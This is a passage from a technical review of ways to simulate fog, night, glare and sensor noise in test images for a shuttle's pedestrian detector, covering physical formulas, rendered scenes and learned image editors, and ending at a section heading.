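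The formula also assumes that the airlight is the same in every direction, which fails in two of the shuttle's conditions. At night, fog glows around street lamps and in the headlight beams and is dark elsewhere. With a low sun, fog is brightest towards the sun because droplets scatter most light only slightly off its course. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), a method for changing the weather in driving videos, adds up the scattered light from every source and weights each one by the angle $\theta$ through which the light has to turn. Its weighting is the Henyey–Greenstein function,

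$$p(\theta) \propto \frac{1 - g^2}{(1 + g^2 - 2g\cos\theta)^{3/2}},$$

with $g = 0.8$. By this function, fog straight in front of the sun scatters about 16 times as much of its light towards the camera as fog 30° to the side. A single value of $A$ can't represent both.

### Sensor noise

Noise has a simpler physical basis. Because photon counts vary by the square root of their average, a pixel that collects $N$ photoelectrons (electrons that light has freed in the sensor) has a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt{N}$. That is near 32 for 1,000 photoelectrons and near 16 for 250. The camera's electronics add *read noise*, whose standard deviation $r$ doesn't depend on the light:

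$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}}.$$

A read noise $r$ of 5 electrons barely changes the signal-to-noise ratio at 1,000 photoelectrons, but lowers it from 5 to 3.5 at 25 photoelectrons. Read noise therefore matters most in the darkest parts of an image, where a pedestrian at night is likely to be.

To turn a daytime photograph into a darker, noisier one, a program first undoes the tone curve and converts each value into an approximate number of photoelectrons. It then divides by the loss of light, draws random counts, multiplies by the camera's gain and applies the tone curve again. The result is slightly too noisy because the original photograph already contains noise. When a pixel goes from 1,000 photoelectrons to 250, its old noise shrinks from 32 electrons to 8, and the new random count adds noise of about 16. Independent noise combines as the square root of the sum of squares,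 so the total is 17.7 electrons, about 12% more than the 15.8 expected for 250 photoelectrons. Averaging several exposures of a still scene before darkening it would avoid most of this excess.

Many programs skip these conversions and add noise to the finished image, which distributes it incorrectly between dark and bright areas. In a camera whose pixels saturate at 4,000 photoelectrons, a dark coat that yields 40 has noise of 6.3 electrons, and a bright wall that yields 3,600 has noise of 60. On a scale of 0 to 255, these are 0.4 and 3.8 grey levels. The tone curve stretches dark values and compresses bright ones, so in the finished image the coat has noise of about 2.3 levels and the wall 1.8. If the tester instead adds noise after the curve, in proportion to the square root of each pixel value, the wall ends up almost three times as noisy as the coat.

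Wang and colleagues add noise with an image-editing library. They set the strength of their Poisson noise, named after the distribution that photon counts follow, to 5, 10 or 15 for the whole image, whereas real photon noise depends on each pixel's brightness.

Two later steps in a camera also change the noise. Each pixel records only one colour, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which turns separate specks into small coloured blotches. JPEG compression then discards some of the finest variation. Hendrycks and Dietterich save ImageNet-C's images as lightly compressed JPEGs after adding the noise, so the added noise is compressed too. But it doesn't go through the tone curve, because they start from finished photographs.

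### Glare

Part of what a low sun does to an image is simple addition. Light that scatters in the windscreen and lens spreads over the picture as a veil of brightness $v$, and the sensor cannot record more than its maximum:

$$I = \min(255,\; J + v).$$

With $v = 100$, the coat goes from 60 to 160 and the wall from 111 to 211. Both look washed out but are still 51 levels apart. With $v = 180$ they become 240 and 255, and with $v = 200$ both are 255, so the pedestrian can no longer be distinguished from the wall.

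*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* uses this formula with a round, soft-edged veil that adds between 255 and 382 grey levels at its centre. A veil of medium strength and size turns a background of grey level 100 completely white within about 270 pixels of the centre. The program places the centre at random, so the glare can appear in the middle of the road surface and doesn't correspond to any height or bearing of the sun. Wang and colleagues simulate "strong light" by brightening the picture, so the added light has no source.

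A more faithful program would calculate the veil from the scene by spreading a little of every pixel's light over its surroundings, as a real lens does. An 8-bit file can't support this because it doesn't record how bright the sun is. Suppose the sun covers 67 pixels of a two-megapixel image and is 100,000 times as bright as the brightest level the camera can record. If the lens spreads 1% of the sun's light evenly over the frame, each pixel gains about 3% of full brightness, enough to raise a black coat from 0 to about 54 after the tone curve. In the file, however, the sun has the value 255, the same as a white van, so spreading 1% of its light adds less than a millionth of full brightness to each pixel and produces no visible glare.

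Automatic exposure makes the loss worse, because a camera facing the sun usually darkens the rest of the picture. A program can imitate this by dividing all the values by four, but a saturated sky then becomes flat grey, whether it was slightly too bright or twenty times too bright. The tester could recover the missing range by combining several exposures of the same scene, or could render the scene instead, since renderers normally calculate brightness without an upper limit.

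### The order of the effects

Simulating fog at night through a smeared windscreen requires several formulas, and the result depends on their order. Light passes through the air, then the windscreen and lens, then reaches the sensor, where noise and saturation occur. Colour interpolation, the tone curve and compression come afterwards. A program that combines these effects should apply them in the same order.

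Suppose the camera noise has a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, and the coat and the wall are 50 m away in fog with a visibility of 100 m. If the program adds fog first and noise second, their contrast of 11 levels is about twice the noise. If it adds noise first, the fog formula also multiplies the noise by 0.22, reducing it to 1.1 levels. The contrast is then ten times the noise, so the pedestrian is far easier to find than in reality. Adding fog to an ordinary photograph has the same effect on a smaller scale, because the formula reduces the photograph's original noise more at greater distances. In a real scene, the bright light from the fog adds photon noise.

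The order also matters when blur is combined with noise. Averaging blocks of nine pixels after adding noise reduces a noise level of 5 to about 1.7, while averaging first leaves it at 5. Becker and colleagues therefore ask anyone who chains such effects to report the order. They describe chains that apply a fixed sequence of effects and chains that draw the effects at random. Random chains are useful for finding surprising failures, but many put the effects in an order that no camera could produce.

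### What the severity levels measure

Becker and colleagues classify the existing formulas by cause and visible effect to make them easier to compare. The four causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing (including rendering and compression), and data transfer faults. The eleven effects include noise, blur, weather, colour and geometry. In practice, the causes and effects combine into twelve groups. Some assignments are debatable. For example, Becker and colleagues list reduced contrast under image processing, while Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute it to lighting and the colour of the object. Becker and colleagues treat the classification of ambiguous cases as a labelling convention, so two testers could reasonably classify the same formula differently.

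Researchers collected 59 formulas for altering images, from three families. Nineteen are in the style of ImageNet-C, which had 15 main corruptions and four extra ones. Another 24 come from research on image quality, where severity levels are spaced according to what people notice. The last 16 imitate camera and system failures, such as a damaged focus motor or a memory fault. They applied every formula at all five levels to the 5,000 validation photographs of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labeled objects. They measured the change with PSNR, LPIPS and SSIM, the last of which compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

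These are some of the PSNR values for the ImageNet-C family, in decibels, where a lower value means a larger change:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatter | 38.7 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Snow | 15.3 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
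| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

At level 1, the mildest, spatter changes a typical pixel by about 3 grey levels and snow by about 44. Even the mildest snow changes the pixels more than the strongest spatter does. The range from mildest to strongest also differs between effects, and is only 2 dB for fog but almost 22 dB for spatter.

By SSIM, frost is also weaker at level 4 than at level 3, although by LPIPS it is slightly stronger. This may be because the formula adds a picture of frost to a dimmed copy of the photograph. If the next level dims the photograph further and leaves the frost unchanged, the result is slightly darker and so closer to the original brightness, but less of the original scene remains. In that case the numbering would be reasonable and PSNR would be misleading. Becker and colleagues treat their measurements as descriptions of the change in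 the image, not as predictions of how difficult the image will be for a detector.

Even formulas with the same name differ between families. Gaussian blur at level 1 measures 27.5 dB in the ImageNet-C family and 50 dB, effectively no change, in the image-quality family. Tone-curve damage, one of the camera failures, changes images a great deal at levels 1 (14.5 dB) and 3 (16.6 dB) but hardly at all at level 2 (29.8 dB).

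A few results look like software faults. JPEG compression in the image-quality family measures between 4.9 and 0.5 dB. Replacing a photograph with a mid-grey rectangle changes no pixel by more than half the range, so it can't score below 6 dB. Compression shouldn't do worse than that, so the pixel values were probably scaled incorrectly, either in the formula or in the measurement. Becker and colleagues don't discuss this row in their main findings, but their table makes such problems easy to spot, which is a good reason to measure a formula's output before using it in a test.

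The researchers then ran the object detector YOLOv10-m on the altered images. At the same numbered level, the ImageNet-C formulas generally reduced its performance more than the image-quality formulas did, as expected, since they were designed as stress tests. Some camera failures made performance drop abruptly. The researchers' software can also renumber the levels by measured change, choosing the original level whose strength is closest to the one requested. This makes blur from two sources comparable, but it doesn't express fog as visibility in metres.

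Some benchmarks mix physical and arbitrary scales. Wang and colleagues use 19 kinds of degradation, most of them at three levels. They simulate rain at 50, 100 and 200 mm per hour and fog with visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m, so the fog does not reach the shuttle's 100 m. For Gaussian noise, they use levels 1, 3 and 5 from a software library. They report that droplets on the lens and Gaussian noise affected segmentation most. That ranking depends on the chosen levels, so stronger fog or weaker noise might change it.

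#### When the image moves and the label does not

Elastic distortion stretches and shifts parts of a picture. ImageNet-C uses it to test classification, where a slight distortion doesn't change the correct label. Detection labels also include the positions of objects, marked by boxes, and the usual software moves the pixels without moving the boxes. Suppose it shifts a pedestrian 9 pixels sideways, and the original box is 40 pixels wide. A perfect box around the shifted pedestrian would overlap the original by 63%, measured as the shared area divided by the area the two boxes cover together. The standard COCO score averages over ten required overlaps, from 50% to 95%, and this box would meet only three of them. If every box were off by this much, a perfect detector would score 30 out of 100.

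Becker and colleagues warn that the measured loss under elastic distortion reflects both poorer images and misplaced labels. In their table, changes are larger at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 to 5 because the milder levels can shift the whole picture further. The fix for the labels is to move the corners of each box, or preferably the object's outline, by the same displacements as the pixels.

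### Rendered scenes

Rendering produces the image, its labels and exact distances from the same scene description, so the image and labels should agree even when objects move. *FogDrive* (2026) takes scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and uses its depth values to add fog with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. The fog program comes from Foggy Synscapes, a set of 25,000 rendered street scenes that Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*. Rendered geometry also helps with blur. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) puts either the near or the far part of a scene out of focus, and gives nearby objects more motion blur than distant ones when the camera moves.

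A simulator such as CARLA has settings for the sun's height and bearing, cloud, rain and fog, and for the camera's ISO, exposure time and lens opening. Drenkow and colleagues varied settings of this kind in Blender when they sampled conditions from a causal graph. A tester can copy the sun's angles directly from the shuttle's test plan. Fog may be harder to set, because CARLA's fog density runs from 0 to 100 with no direct conversion to visibility. A tester can calibrate it by rendering a black and a white board side by side at a known distance $d$. If their contrast falls from $C_0$ in clear air to $C$ in fog, the fog's extinction coefficient is $\beta = \ln(C_0/C)/d$.

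Simulators that must run in real time also simplify the physics, typically treating fog as a colour that gets stronger with distance and lens flare as a pattern drawn over the finished picture. *SynFog* (2024) instead uses path tracing, which follows simulated light as it scatters inside the fog. It then passes the result through a camera model. The method handles several lamps and light reflected from buildings, so it suits fog at night, but it takes much more computation. Wang and colleagues consider images from platforms like CARLA poor at reproducing the faults of car cameras in particular.

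#### Copies of real drives

In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) rebuilt five drives from the KITTI dataset in the game engine Unity so that they could compare rendered scenes with real ones. They called the result Virtual KITTI. They took the camera's path and each car's position, size and direction from KITTI's records, and placed trees, buildings and side roads by hand. They set the sun's direction and strength by comparing the shadows with those in the real video. Each virtual world took about one person-day to build. They rendered every drive as a plain copy, or *clone*, and in seven variations: two camera angles, morning, sunset, overcast, fog and rain.

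The labels come from rendering each moment several times. One pass produces the picture, a second records the distance of every pixel, and a third draws each object in its own flat colour, which gives the masks. A fourth records how every pixel moves between frames. The program calculates the boxes by projecting each car's three-dimensional box onto the image.

These labels need no manual work, but they are not always sensible, because the program also draws a box around a car hidden behind a lorry. Gaidon and colleagues therefore compare the number of visible pixels with the area of the box, and ignore cars that are too small or too hidden. They set the limits for each drive to match the choices of KITTI's human annotators as closely as possible. In fog, they also calculate each car's visibility from the fog formula.

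Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, rendered the same five drives with newer graphics and added a second camera for stereo vision. A car tracker's accuracy, a score that combines misses, false alarms and confused identities, averaged 91.5% on the real videos and 91.2% on the rendered clones. However, they tuned the tracker for each pair of videos to do well on both, which made similar scores more likely. The results differed more on other measures. For example, the tracker followed 91.7% of the real cars for most of their time in view, but only 79.7% of the cloned ones.

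A stereo algorithm not tuned in this way had an average error rate of 16.1% on the real drives and 16.0% on the clones. Individual drives differed more from their clones than these averages suggest, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. On one highway drive the rate was 22.3%, compared with 14.3% on its clone. Fog raised the average on the clones to 22.0%, and this 6-point increase is smaller than the 8-point difference between the highway drive and its clone.

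Since both versions of Virtual KITTI use the same roads, cars and camera paths, they also reveal how much depends on the way a program renders a condition. This table shows the change in tracking accuracy relative to the clone, in percentage points:

| Condition | Virtual KITTI 1.3.1 | Virtual KITTI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | −6.4 | −0.9 |
| Sunset | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Overcast | −4.5 | −0.3 |
| Rain | −29.8 | −16.5 |
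| Fog | −72.8 | −79.6 |

Fog and rain are the worst conditions in both versions, but rain does almost twice as much harm in the older one. Cabon and colleagues say the conditions are implemented too differently to compare. A test result for "rain" therefore applies only to the program that rendered it until someone compares that program's rain with real rain.

Newer graphics don't guarantee a closer match to real video. On one drive, a program that estimates depth from a single camera had an average relative error of 11% on the real video, 16% on the older rendered clone and 23% on the newer one.

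The shuttle's tester can't use these datasets directly because Gaidon and colleagues labeled only cars, but the method would work for the shuttle's own route. If the operator has recorded the positions of the camera and pedestrians, the tester can build a clone of the real video, check that the detector finds about the same people in both, and only then add fog.

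## Images edited or generated by learned models

A street at night has lit windows, headlight beams, reflections in car paint and a sky coloured by street lamps. Writing a formula for each would be laborious, and rendering them requires a three-dimensional model of the street. The alternative is to train a network on many photographs and have it produce similar images.

The tester still has to specify the condition, commonly in one of three ways. A *text prompt* describes it, as in "a street in dense fog". A *target set* is a folder of images that show it, such as night photographs, which the network learns to imitate. A *learned direction* is a stored adjustment to the network, for instance towards snow, that the tester can apply weakly or strongly. None of the three contains a physical quantity. The fog formula does, so a tester who sets $\beta$ to 0.03 per metre can calculate how the fog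 changes the appearance of a coat 50 m away. The word "fog" in a prompt produces whatever the training images captioned "fog" tend to have in common.

Most current image generators are *diffusion models*. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned photographs and the network learns to remove it. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. The result is roughly a random draw from $p(x \mid t)$, the distribution of images that go with the text $t$. A robustness test, however, requires the same scene with only the condition changed. If photographs captioned "fog" show more forests and fewer crowds than other photographs, the generated fog scenes probably will too. The night drives on wider roads had the same problem, but here the tester can't inspect the photographs that caused it.

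### Keeping the scene or making a new one

An editing model tries to change only the condition in an existing image. The tester can reuse the original boxes if every pedestrian stays in place, and can compare the detector's results on the same people before and after the edit. A model that generates a whole new image offers neither advantage, so somebody has to label the result or the tester has to limit the test to what the prompt implies. But it can produce scenes that nobody has photographed.

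One way to edit with a diffusion model is to add noise to the photograph and then remove it under a new description. The noisy image is

$$x_a = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $a$ is between 0 and 1. With $a$ near 1, most outlines survive and little can change. With $a$ near 0, almost everything can. A setting that allows a convincing night may therefore also allow a distant pedestrian to disappear.

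Another way is to give the model the outlines of the original photograph separately. In *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one network writes a caption for the photograph. A language model then picks out the words that can change without affecting the label, proposes alternatives and rewrites the caption, for example from cloudy to snowy weather. A diffusion model draws a picture from the new caption and an edge map of the original. The tester sets the strength of the edit by choosing how many alternatives the language model applies at once, so a stronger edit changes more factors but doesn't make fog denser.

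Human judges found that over 99.7% of the edited ImageNet pictures kept their labels, but those labels are class names, which are easier to preserve than the position of a small pedestrian. The edge map is also a problem for fog, because it guides the model to keep the outlines of distant objects, which real fog erases.

### Translating one set of images into another

A network could learn to turn day into night from pairs of photographs that show the same street and the same people in both conditions. Such pairs hardly exist, because people move. *CycleGAN* needs only a set of day images and a separate set of night images. It trains one network, $G$, to turn day into night and another, $F$, to turn night into day. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish real images from translated ones. Training reduces the total

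$$L = L_{\text{night}}(G) + L_{\text{day}}(F) + \lambda\big(\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1\big),$$

averaged over day images $x$ and night images $y$. The first two terms penalise images that the discriminators recognise as translations. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, requires a round trip to restore the original. If $G$ removed a pedestrian, $F$ would normally have no way of knowing where to put them back.

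The round-trip test protects the content only partly. Suppose that 60% of the day images contain pedestrians but only 20% of the night images do. If $G$ merely darkens the scene, 60% of its night images contain pedestrians, so a pedestrian becomes evidence that an image is a translation. $G$ can then reduce its penalty by erasing pedestrians, and it can still pass the round-trip test if it leaves a faint pattern in the pixels from which $F$ can restore them. If the day and night images are chosen to have similar content, erasing pedestrians reduces the penalty much less. The strength of the change also can't be set, because $G$ produces whatever kind of night its target set contains.

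CycleGAN can also make simulator images look more like photographs. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, used it to test a network that divides images of Mars landscapes into soil, sand, bedrock and rocks. They trained CycleGAN on 15,453 images from a Mars simulator and 16,064 real ones. A tester chooses the rover's position and direction, the simulator renders the view, and CycleGAN makes it look like a photograph.

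Attaoui and Pastore compared CycleGAN with Pix2PixHD, which learns from paired examples and turns the simulator's label map directly into a realistic image. Because Pix2PixHD starts from the labels, its images are more likely to match them. CycleGAN may leave out a small rock that the simulator drew, so they did not use the simulator's labels to measure accuracy on CycleGAN's images.

Researchers looked for a network's mistakes with a test that needs no labels. It runs the network on an image and its mirror image, mirrors one of the answers, and compares the two. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. A search program used this test to find difficult rover positions. The researchers checked the method on images from Pix2PixHD, for which they had labels. The network's median overlap score was 0.64 on images from random positions, 0.50 on those found by a search that used the labels, and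 0.44 on those found with the mirror test. The mirror test is therefore good at finding some failures, but it would miss a failure if a pedestrian detector overlooked the same person in both versions, which could easily happen in dense fog.

### Filling a gap in a test set

Hashemi and colleagues used image translation to add night images to two test sets that had too few. One was their set of 964 wildlife pictures, 100 of them taken at night. The other had 1,000 day images and 100 night images from BDD100K. They wanted to detect the gap without condition labels, fill it with translated images and check the result.

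To find the gap, they wrote eight pairs of opposite descriptions, including day and night, clear and rainy, and flare and no flare. A model similar to CLIP converts the images and descriptions into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, then tags each image with the description in each pair whose embedding is closer to the image's. The model tagged 99 wildlife images as night, with precision and recall both about 95%, and 101 driving images, with both about 98%.

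#### Which gaps matter

Not every rare condition affects the system under test. To estimate which ones do, Hashemi and colleagues took image embeddings from a vision network meant to stand in for that system and sorted them into six clusters. For each tag $a$ they calculated what they call cluster recall,

$$R(a) = \max_k \frac{n_{a,k}}{n_a},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of images with the tag and $n_{a,k}$ the number of those in cluster $k$. Night had the highest value in both sets. It scored 79% for wildlife, ahead of winter at 60%, and 81% for driving, ahead of rain at 50%. They interpret a high value as a sign that the condition strongly affects the network.

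The tag "day" scored very low, although it separates the same two groups of images. Hashemi and colleagues describe this as intended. The test favours rare conditions because a few images are more likely to share a cluster than many. The score therefore mixes rarity with influence. It also has no natural zero, since a tag assigned at random would score about 50% if half of all the images were in one cluster. Comparing each tag with random groups of the same size would fix this. Even then, a high score would show only that the condition changes the network's internal description of the image, which does not necessarily make its answers worse.

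#### Translation and the embedding checks

They then trained a separate translator for each dataset, using real day and night images from that dataset's training split. The translator, CycleGAN-Turbo, combines CycleGAN's method of translating an image to the other condition and back with a pretrained diffusion model that works in a single step. They report that handwritten prompts for a general image model were unreliable for this purpose.

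Translating day images into night images is more useful when the tester's real night images have no labels. The translator needs real night images but not labels for them, and the translated images can keep the boxes from the day images. A tester who has enough labeled night images could simply test on those.

Hashemi and colleagues checked the translated images against real night images using two measures of distance between sets of images, where lower values mean a closer match. Drift uses embeddings from the same network as the clustering test, while FID is a common measure based on a standard network. The team also swapped the translators, so that the one trained on wildlife pictures edited the driving scenes and vice versa.

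| Images compared with real night | Wildlife, drift | Wildlife, FID | Driving, drift | Driving, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.290 | 299.73 | 0.514 | 172.66 |
| Night, matching translator | 0.104 | 168.28 | 0.122 | 67.88 |
| Night, swapped translator | 0.240 | 301.00 | 0.949 | 214.03 |

The matching translators brought the images much closer to real night. On three of the four measures, images from the swapped translators were further from real night than the unedited day images were.

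Two other checks test whether the new images fill gaps. The first measures the distance from each night image to its 20th-nearest neighbour. In the driving set, this distance fell from 0.334 to 0.255 when the researchers added translated images to the real night images. The second divides the embedding space into bins and measures the share that contain at least one image. This share rose from 0.582 to 0.702 when they added the translated images to the whole set. These checks are weaker evidence, because adding any image can never increase the distance to the nearest neighbours or empty a bin.

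#### The choice between two models

The researchers tested the two wildlife models from the earlier comparison and a similar pair of driving detectors, one trained only on day images and one on day and night images. None of the four was trained on translated images. The wildlife scores below are F1 scores. The driving scores are average precision, which reflects both misses and false alarms. For these scores, a predicted box is correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%.

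| Test images | Wildlife, day-trained | Wildlife, day-and-night-trained | Driving, day-trained | Driving, day-and-night-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Translated night | 0.100 | 0.452 | 0.372 | 0.411 |
| Real night | 0.073 | 0.445 | 0.354 | 0.411 |
| Original set, few night images | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| With translated night added | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.403 | 0.417 |
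| With real night added | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.427 | 0.443 |

On both original test sets, driving and wildlife, the day-trained model scores slightly higher, so a tester would choose the model that is worse at night. Adding translated night images reverses the choice in both cases, as adding real night images does.

The differences behind the detectors' reversal are small. The day-trained detector leads by 0.005 on the original set but trails by 0.014 with translated images and 0.016 with real ones, and Hashemi and colleagues give no margins of error. The comparison is also a fairly easy test of the translated images. Only one detector had trained on night images, so even a rough imitation of night could give that detector the higher score. Choosing between two detectors with similar night training would require a closer imitation.

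Both detectors score at least as well on translated night images as on real ones. But when day images are added, both score about 0.025 lower with the translated night images than with the real ones. This is possible because average precision ranks the boxes from all images together by confidence, so the combined score isn't an average of the day and night scores.

#### Wrong-looking night, nearly the right score

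On wildlife pictures made by the swapped translator, the two models scored 0.282 and 0.341, far from their 0.073 and 0.445 on real night images, as the embedding checks would suggest. On driving scenes made by the swapped translator, they scored 0.366 and 0.409, unexpectedly close to the real 0.354 and 0.411. This was even though the driving images had a drift of 0.949 and came from a translator that had learned the mostly greyscale infrared look of wildlife cameras.

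Hashemi and colleagues conclude that embeddings of whole images miss the fine detail that detection depends on. They suspect that the translators blur this detail because the underlying diffusion model has limited resolution. If so, the detectors may have lost accuracy partly because small cars were blurred, and the loss may have matched the effect of darkness by coincidence. Blur is unlikely to explain everything, because the detector trained on night images kept a lead of about 0.04. A tester could measure the damage by passing real night images through the day-to-night translator, which should return them almost unchanged. Any drop in the detector's score would then come from the translator.

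#### Rain and snow

The method worked less well for weather. In sets of 1,000 clear driving images mixed with 100 rainy or snowy ones, rain tags had a precision of 78% and a recall of 72%. For snow, the researchers used "winter" as a substitute, and both figures were 79%. Most errors were images that matched the two opposite descriptions almost equally well, so a tester could have a person check those images.

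The clustering test was less reliable too. In the rain set, rain scored 71.7% and night 66.7%, partly because some images that BDD100K labels as daytime were taken at night. In the snow set, rain again came first, with 71.4% of only 35 images, and winter came third with 49.5%. A tester relying on this ranking would have worked on rain before snow.

Hashemi and colleagues got these results only after replacing a standard ImageNet network with one trained to recognise weather. The ImageNet network gave clear and bad-weather scenes similar embeddings because they contained the same objects. The weather network separates rain from clear air whether or not rain affects a detector, so its clusters are weak evidence of how much the weather matters for detection.

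With this network, translation reduced the drift from real rain from 0.400 to 0.062, and from real snow from 0.246 to 0.036. FID improved by only about 10% for each. The edits often just darkened the sky and the overall tone, while the real images had wet roads, umbrellas or bare trees. The researchers report no detection scores for rain or snow. They also note that the round trip makes it hard to remove daytime shadows, a problem that fog formulas share.

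### Generating images from a written requirement

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generated new images from the wording of requirements. Each requirement has the form "if the image contains X, the system shall do Y". For example, if a vehicle is within 10 m, in front and in the same lane, the driving network shall not accelerate.

They first tagged a set of training images with the terms in the requirements, such as "in the same lane". For driving images, a program derived the tags from a graph of the objects in the scene and their positions. For other images, they could ask a vision-language model yes-or-no questions. They then selected the images that satisfied the "if" part and used them to fine-tune the image generator Flux, with the requirement's wording as the caption. Finally, they prompted the tuned generator with the same wording and checked whether the tested network's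 output satisfied the "shall" part.

This makes detailed labels unnecessary, because the requirement defines which outputs are acceptable. The shuttle's tester could use this method to check that the detector reports at least one person whenever someone is standing in the lane, but the test could not show whether the box was in the right place.

Fine-tuning was necessary because, with only a prompt, Flux produced cars driving in the wrong direction and changed the camera height. The researchers used *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to give $W' = W + BA$. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, thin matrices of width 4 contain 24,000 numbers instead of 9 million, so a small set of images can be enough. Training took about 80 minutes per driving requirement on one processor. Each condition is either present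 or absent, with no control over its strength.

Across 19 requirements covering handwritten digits, faces and driving, automatic classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated images matched the "if" part of the requirement. The average for driving was 82.3%. The driving images came from the CARLA simulator, so the generator learned to imitate a simulator rather than real roads.

Mozumder and colleagues estimate that false alarms, in which the network fails on an image that doesn't match the requirement, stayed below 11.5% of all tests, not of failures. One requirement says that the network shall accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 m ahead. The network failed on about 11% of the images, and all 30 failures that the researchers inspected were false alarms because there was a vehicle within 10 m. The estimated false-alarm rate for this requirement was therefore 11.3%.

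They suspected that the generator had not learned what 10 m looks like. The training images for this requirement included some with a vehicle 16 to 25 m ahead, which is allowed, but the generator sometimes placed the vehicle too close. When they removed those images and trained again, only one test in 1,000 failed. But removing the images only makes the generator avoid scenes with a vehicle at a moderate distance, without teaching it what 10 m looks like. A test of the 10 m limit ought to include such scenes.

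### Editing one feature at a time

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, tested whether a network still meets a requirement when something irrelevant changes. For each requirement, they started with 100 images on which the network behaved correctly. They prompted an image editor to change one feature, such as the background, and leave everything else alone. They made ten edits of each image, which gave 1,000 tests per requirement.

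When an edit made the network fail, a vision-language model compared the edited image with the original and described what had changed. A program grouped similar descriptions, and the next round of edits targeted the most common ones. The features form a tree, so the search can move from "vehicle in front" to "colour" and then to "green". The search can also find features that nobody listed, such as the colour teal.

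The driving network wrongly accelerated in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle in front was changed to green, 11.3% when it was changed to blue, and 10.5% when it was changed to a truck. Changing it to a green truck caused failures in 25.5% of tests, fewer than changing only the color to green.

On average, 93.4% of the edited images still matched the requirement. For the green vehicle, a match means that a vehicle was still close ahead in the same lane, but not that the road, the light and everything else stayed the same. Broad prompts make these other changes a serious problem. With the prompt to change the background, the network failed 63.7%, 90.3% and 85.6% of the tests for three requirements. Changing only the lighting caused failures in 19.2% and 29.1% of tests for two of them. A background edit evidently changes several things at once. However, background edits caused no failures for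 four other driving requirements, so the editing process alone did not always cause failures.

Testing with a broad prompt can also miss a problem. When Mozumder and colleagues asked for different weather in images of Mars, the editor mostly produced strong winds, and the network still found the big rocks every time. When they asked specifically for a dust storm, the network failed in 2.4% of tests. Sun glare caused no failures, but the prompt did not specify the sun's height or brightness, so operators cannot derive a usable limit from the result.

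### Fog without metres

A *slider* offers finer control than a prompt. It uses the same kind of thin tables as low-rank adaptation but multiplies them by a number that the tester chooses:

$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

With $s = 0$, the generator works as before. With tables trained to add snow, raising $s$ in small steps should gradually add more snow, and starting from the same noise each time helps keep the scene similar. *CNS-Bench* uses sliders to test image classifiers under such gradual changes.

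Increasing $s$ gradually can show where a system begins to fail. For example, one classifier might keep an accuracy of 80% up to $s = 1.5$ and drop to 50% at $s = 2$, while another declines steadily to 60% at $s = 2$. The second would score higher in a test at $s = 2$ alone, even if snow that heavy is rare on the route.

But $s$ multiplies a change in the network's weights, not the density of snow or fog. Fog at $s = 2$ need not be twice as dense as at $s = 1$, and the same value can produce fog of different density in images of two streets. Prompts such as "light fog" and "dense fog" don't specify a density either. If a tester reports that the detector fails at $s = 1.5$, the operator therefore can't tell whether it would fail at a visibility of 100 m.

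The tester can measure the visibility in edited fog if the distances to objects are known, for instance from a lidar. The calculation is the same as for calibrating a simulator with two boards, but uses the contrast between neighbouring surfaces before and after the edit. If 55% of the contrast remains at 20 m and 30% at 40 m, both give a $\beta$ of about 0.030, or 100 m visibility. If 40% remains at both distances, the first gives a visibility of 65 m and the second 131 m, so no single figure describes the fog. The tester could discard such edits and keep those that happen to be near 100 m, but it would usually be simpler to use the fog formula in the first place. The tester can't make this measurement on a newly generated image, because it has no clear version and no recorded distances.

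Edits that add fog with the correct visibility may also change other things in the images. If they make more roads wet, for example, the wet roads may cause part of the drop in the detector's score, as distance did on the night drives. The tester can look for such side effects by tagging the images before and after the edit, but this only detects changes in attributes that somebody thought to tag.

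## Whether a test image shows its condition and keeps its label

Suppose the shuttle's tester edits a photograph of a street in clear weather to show fog with 100 m visibility. Before using the image, the tester needs to check whether the fog has the intended density, the rest of the scene is unchanged, and the boxes around the pedestrians are still correct. An image can fail any one of these checks and pass the other two.

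If the visibility in the image is 300 m, finding everyone in it is no evidence that the detector works at 100 m, even if the street and the boxes are perfect. An edit may also add fog of the right density but change the rest of the scene, for example by making the road wet. And if the editor paints a hedge over a distant pedestrian, the old box now surrounds a hedge. A detector that correctly reports nobody there is then marked wrong, which is a *false failure*, and a detector that takes the hedge for a person is credited with a correct detection.

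In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) point out that programs for generating test images often rely on the assumption that a small alteration leaves the label correct. They add that many studies focus on producing failures and give too little attention to image quality.

### A few invalid images can cause most of the failures

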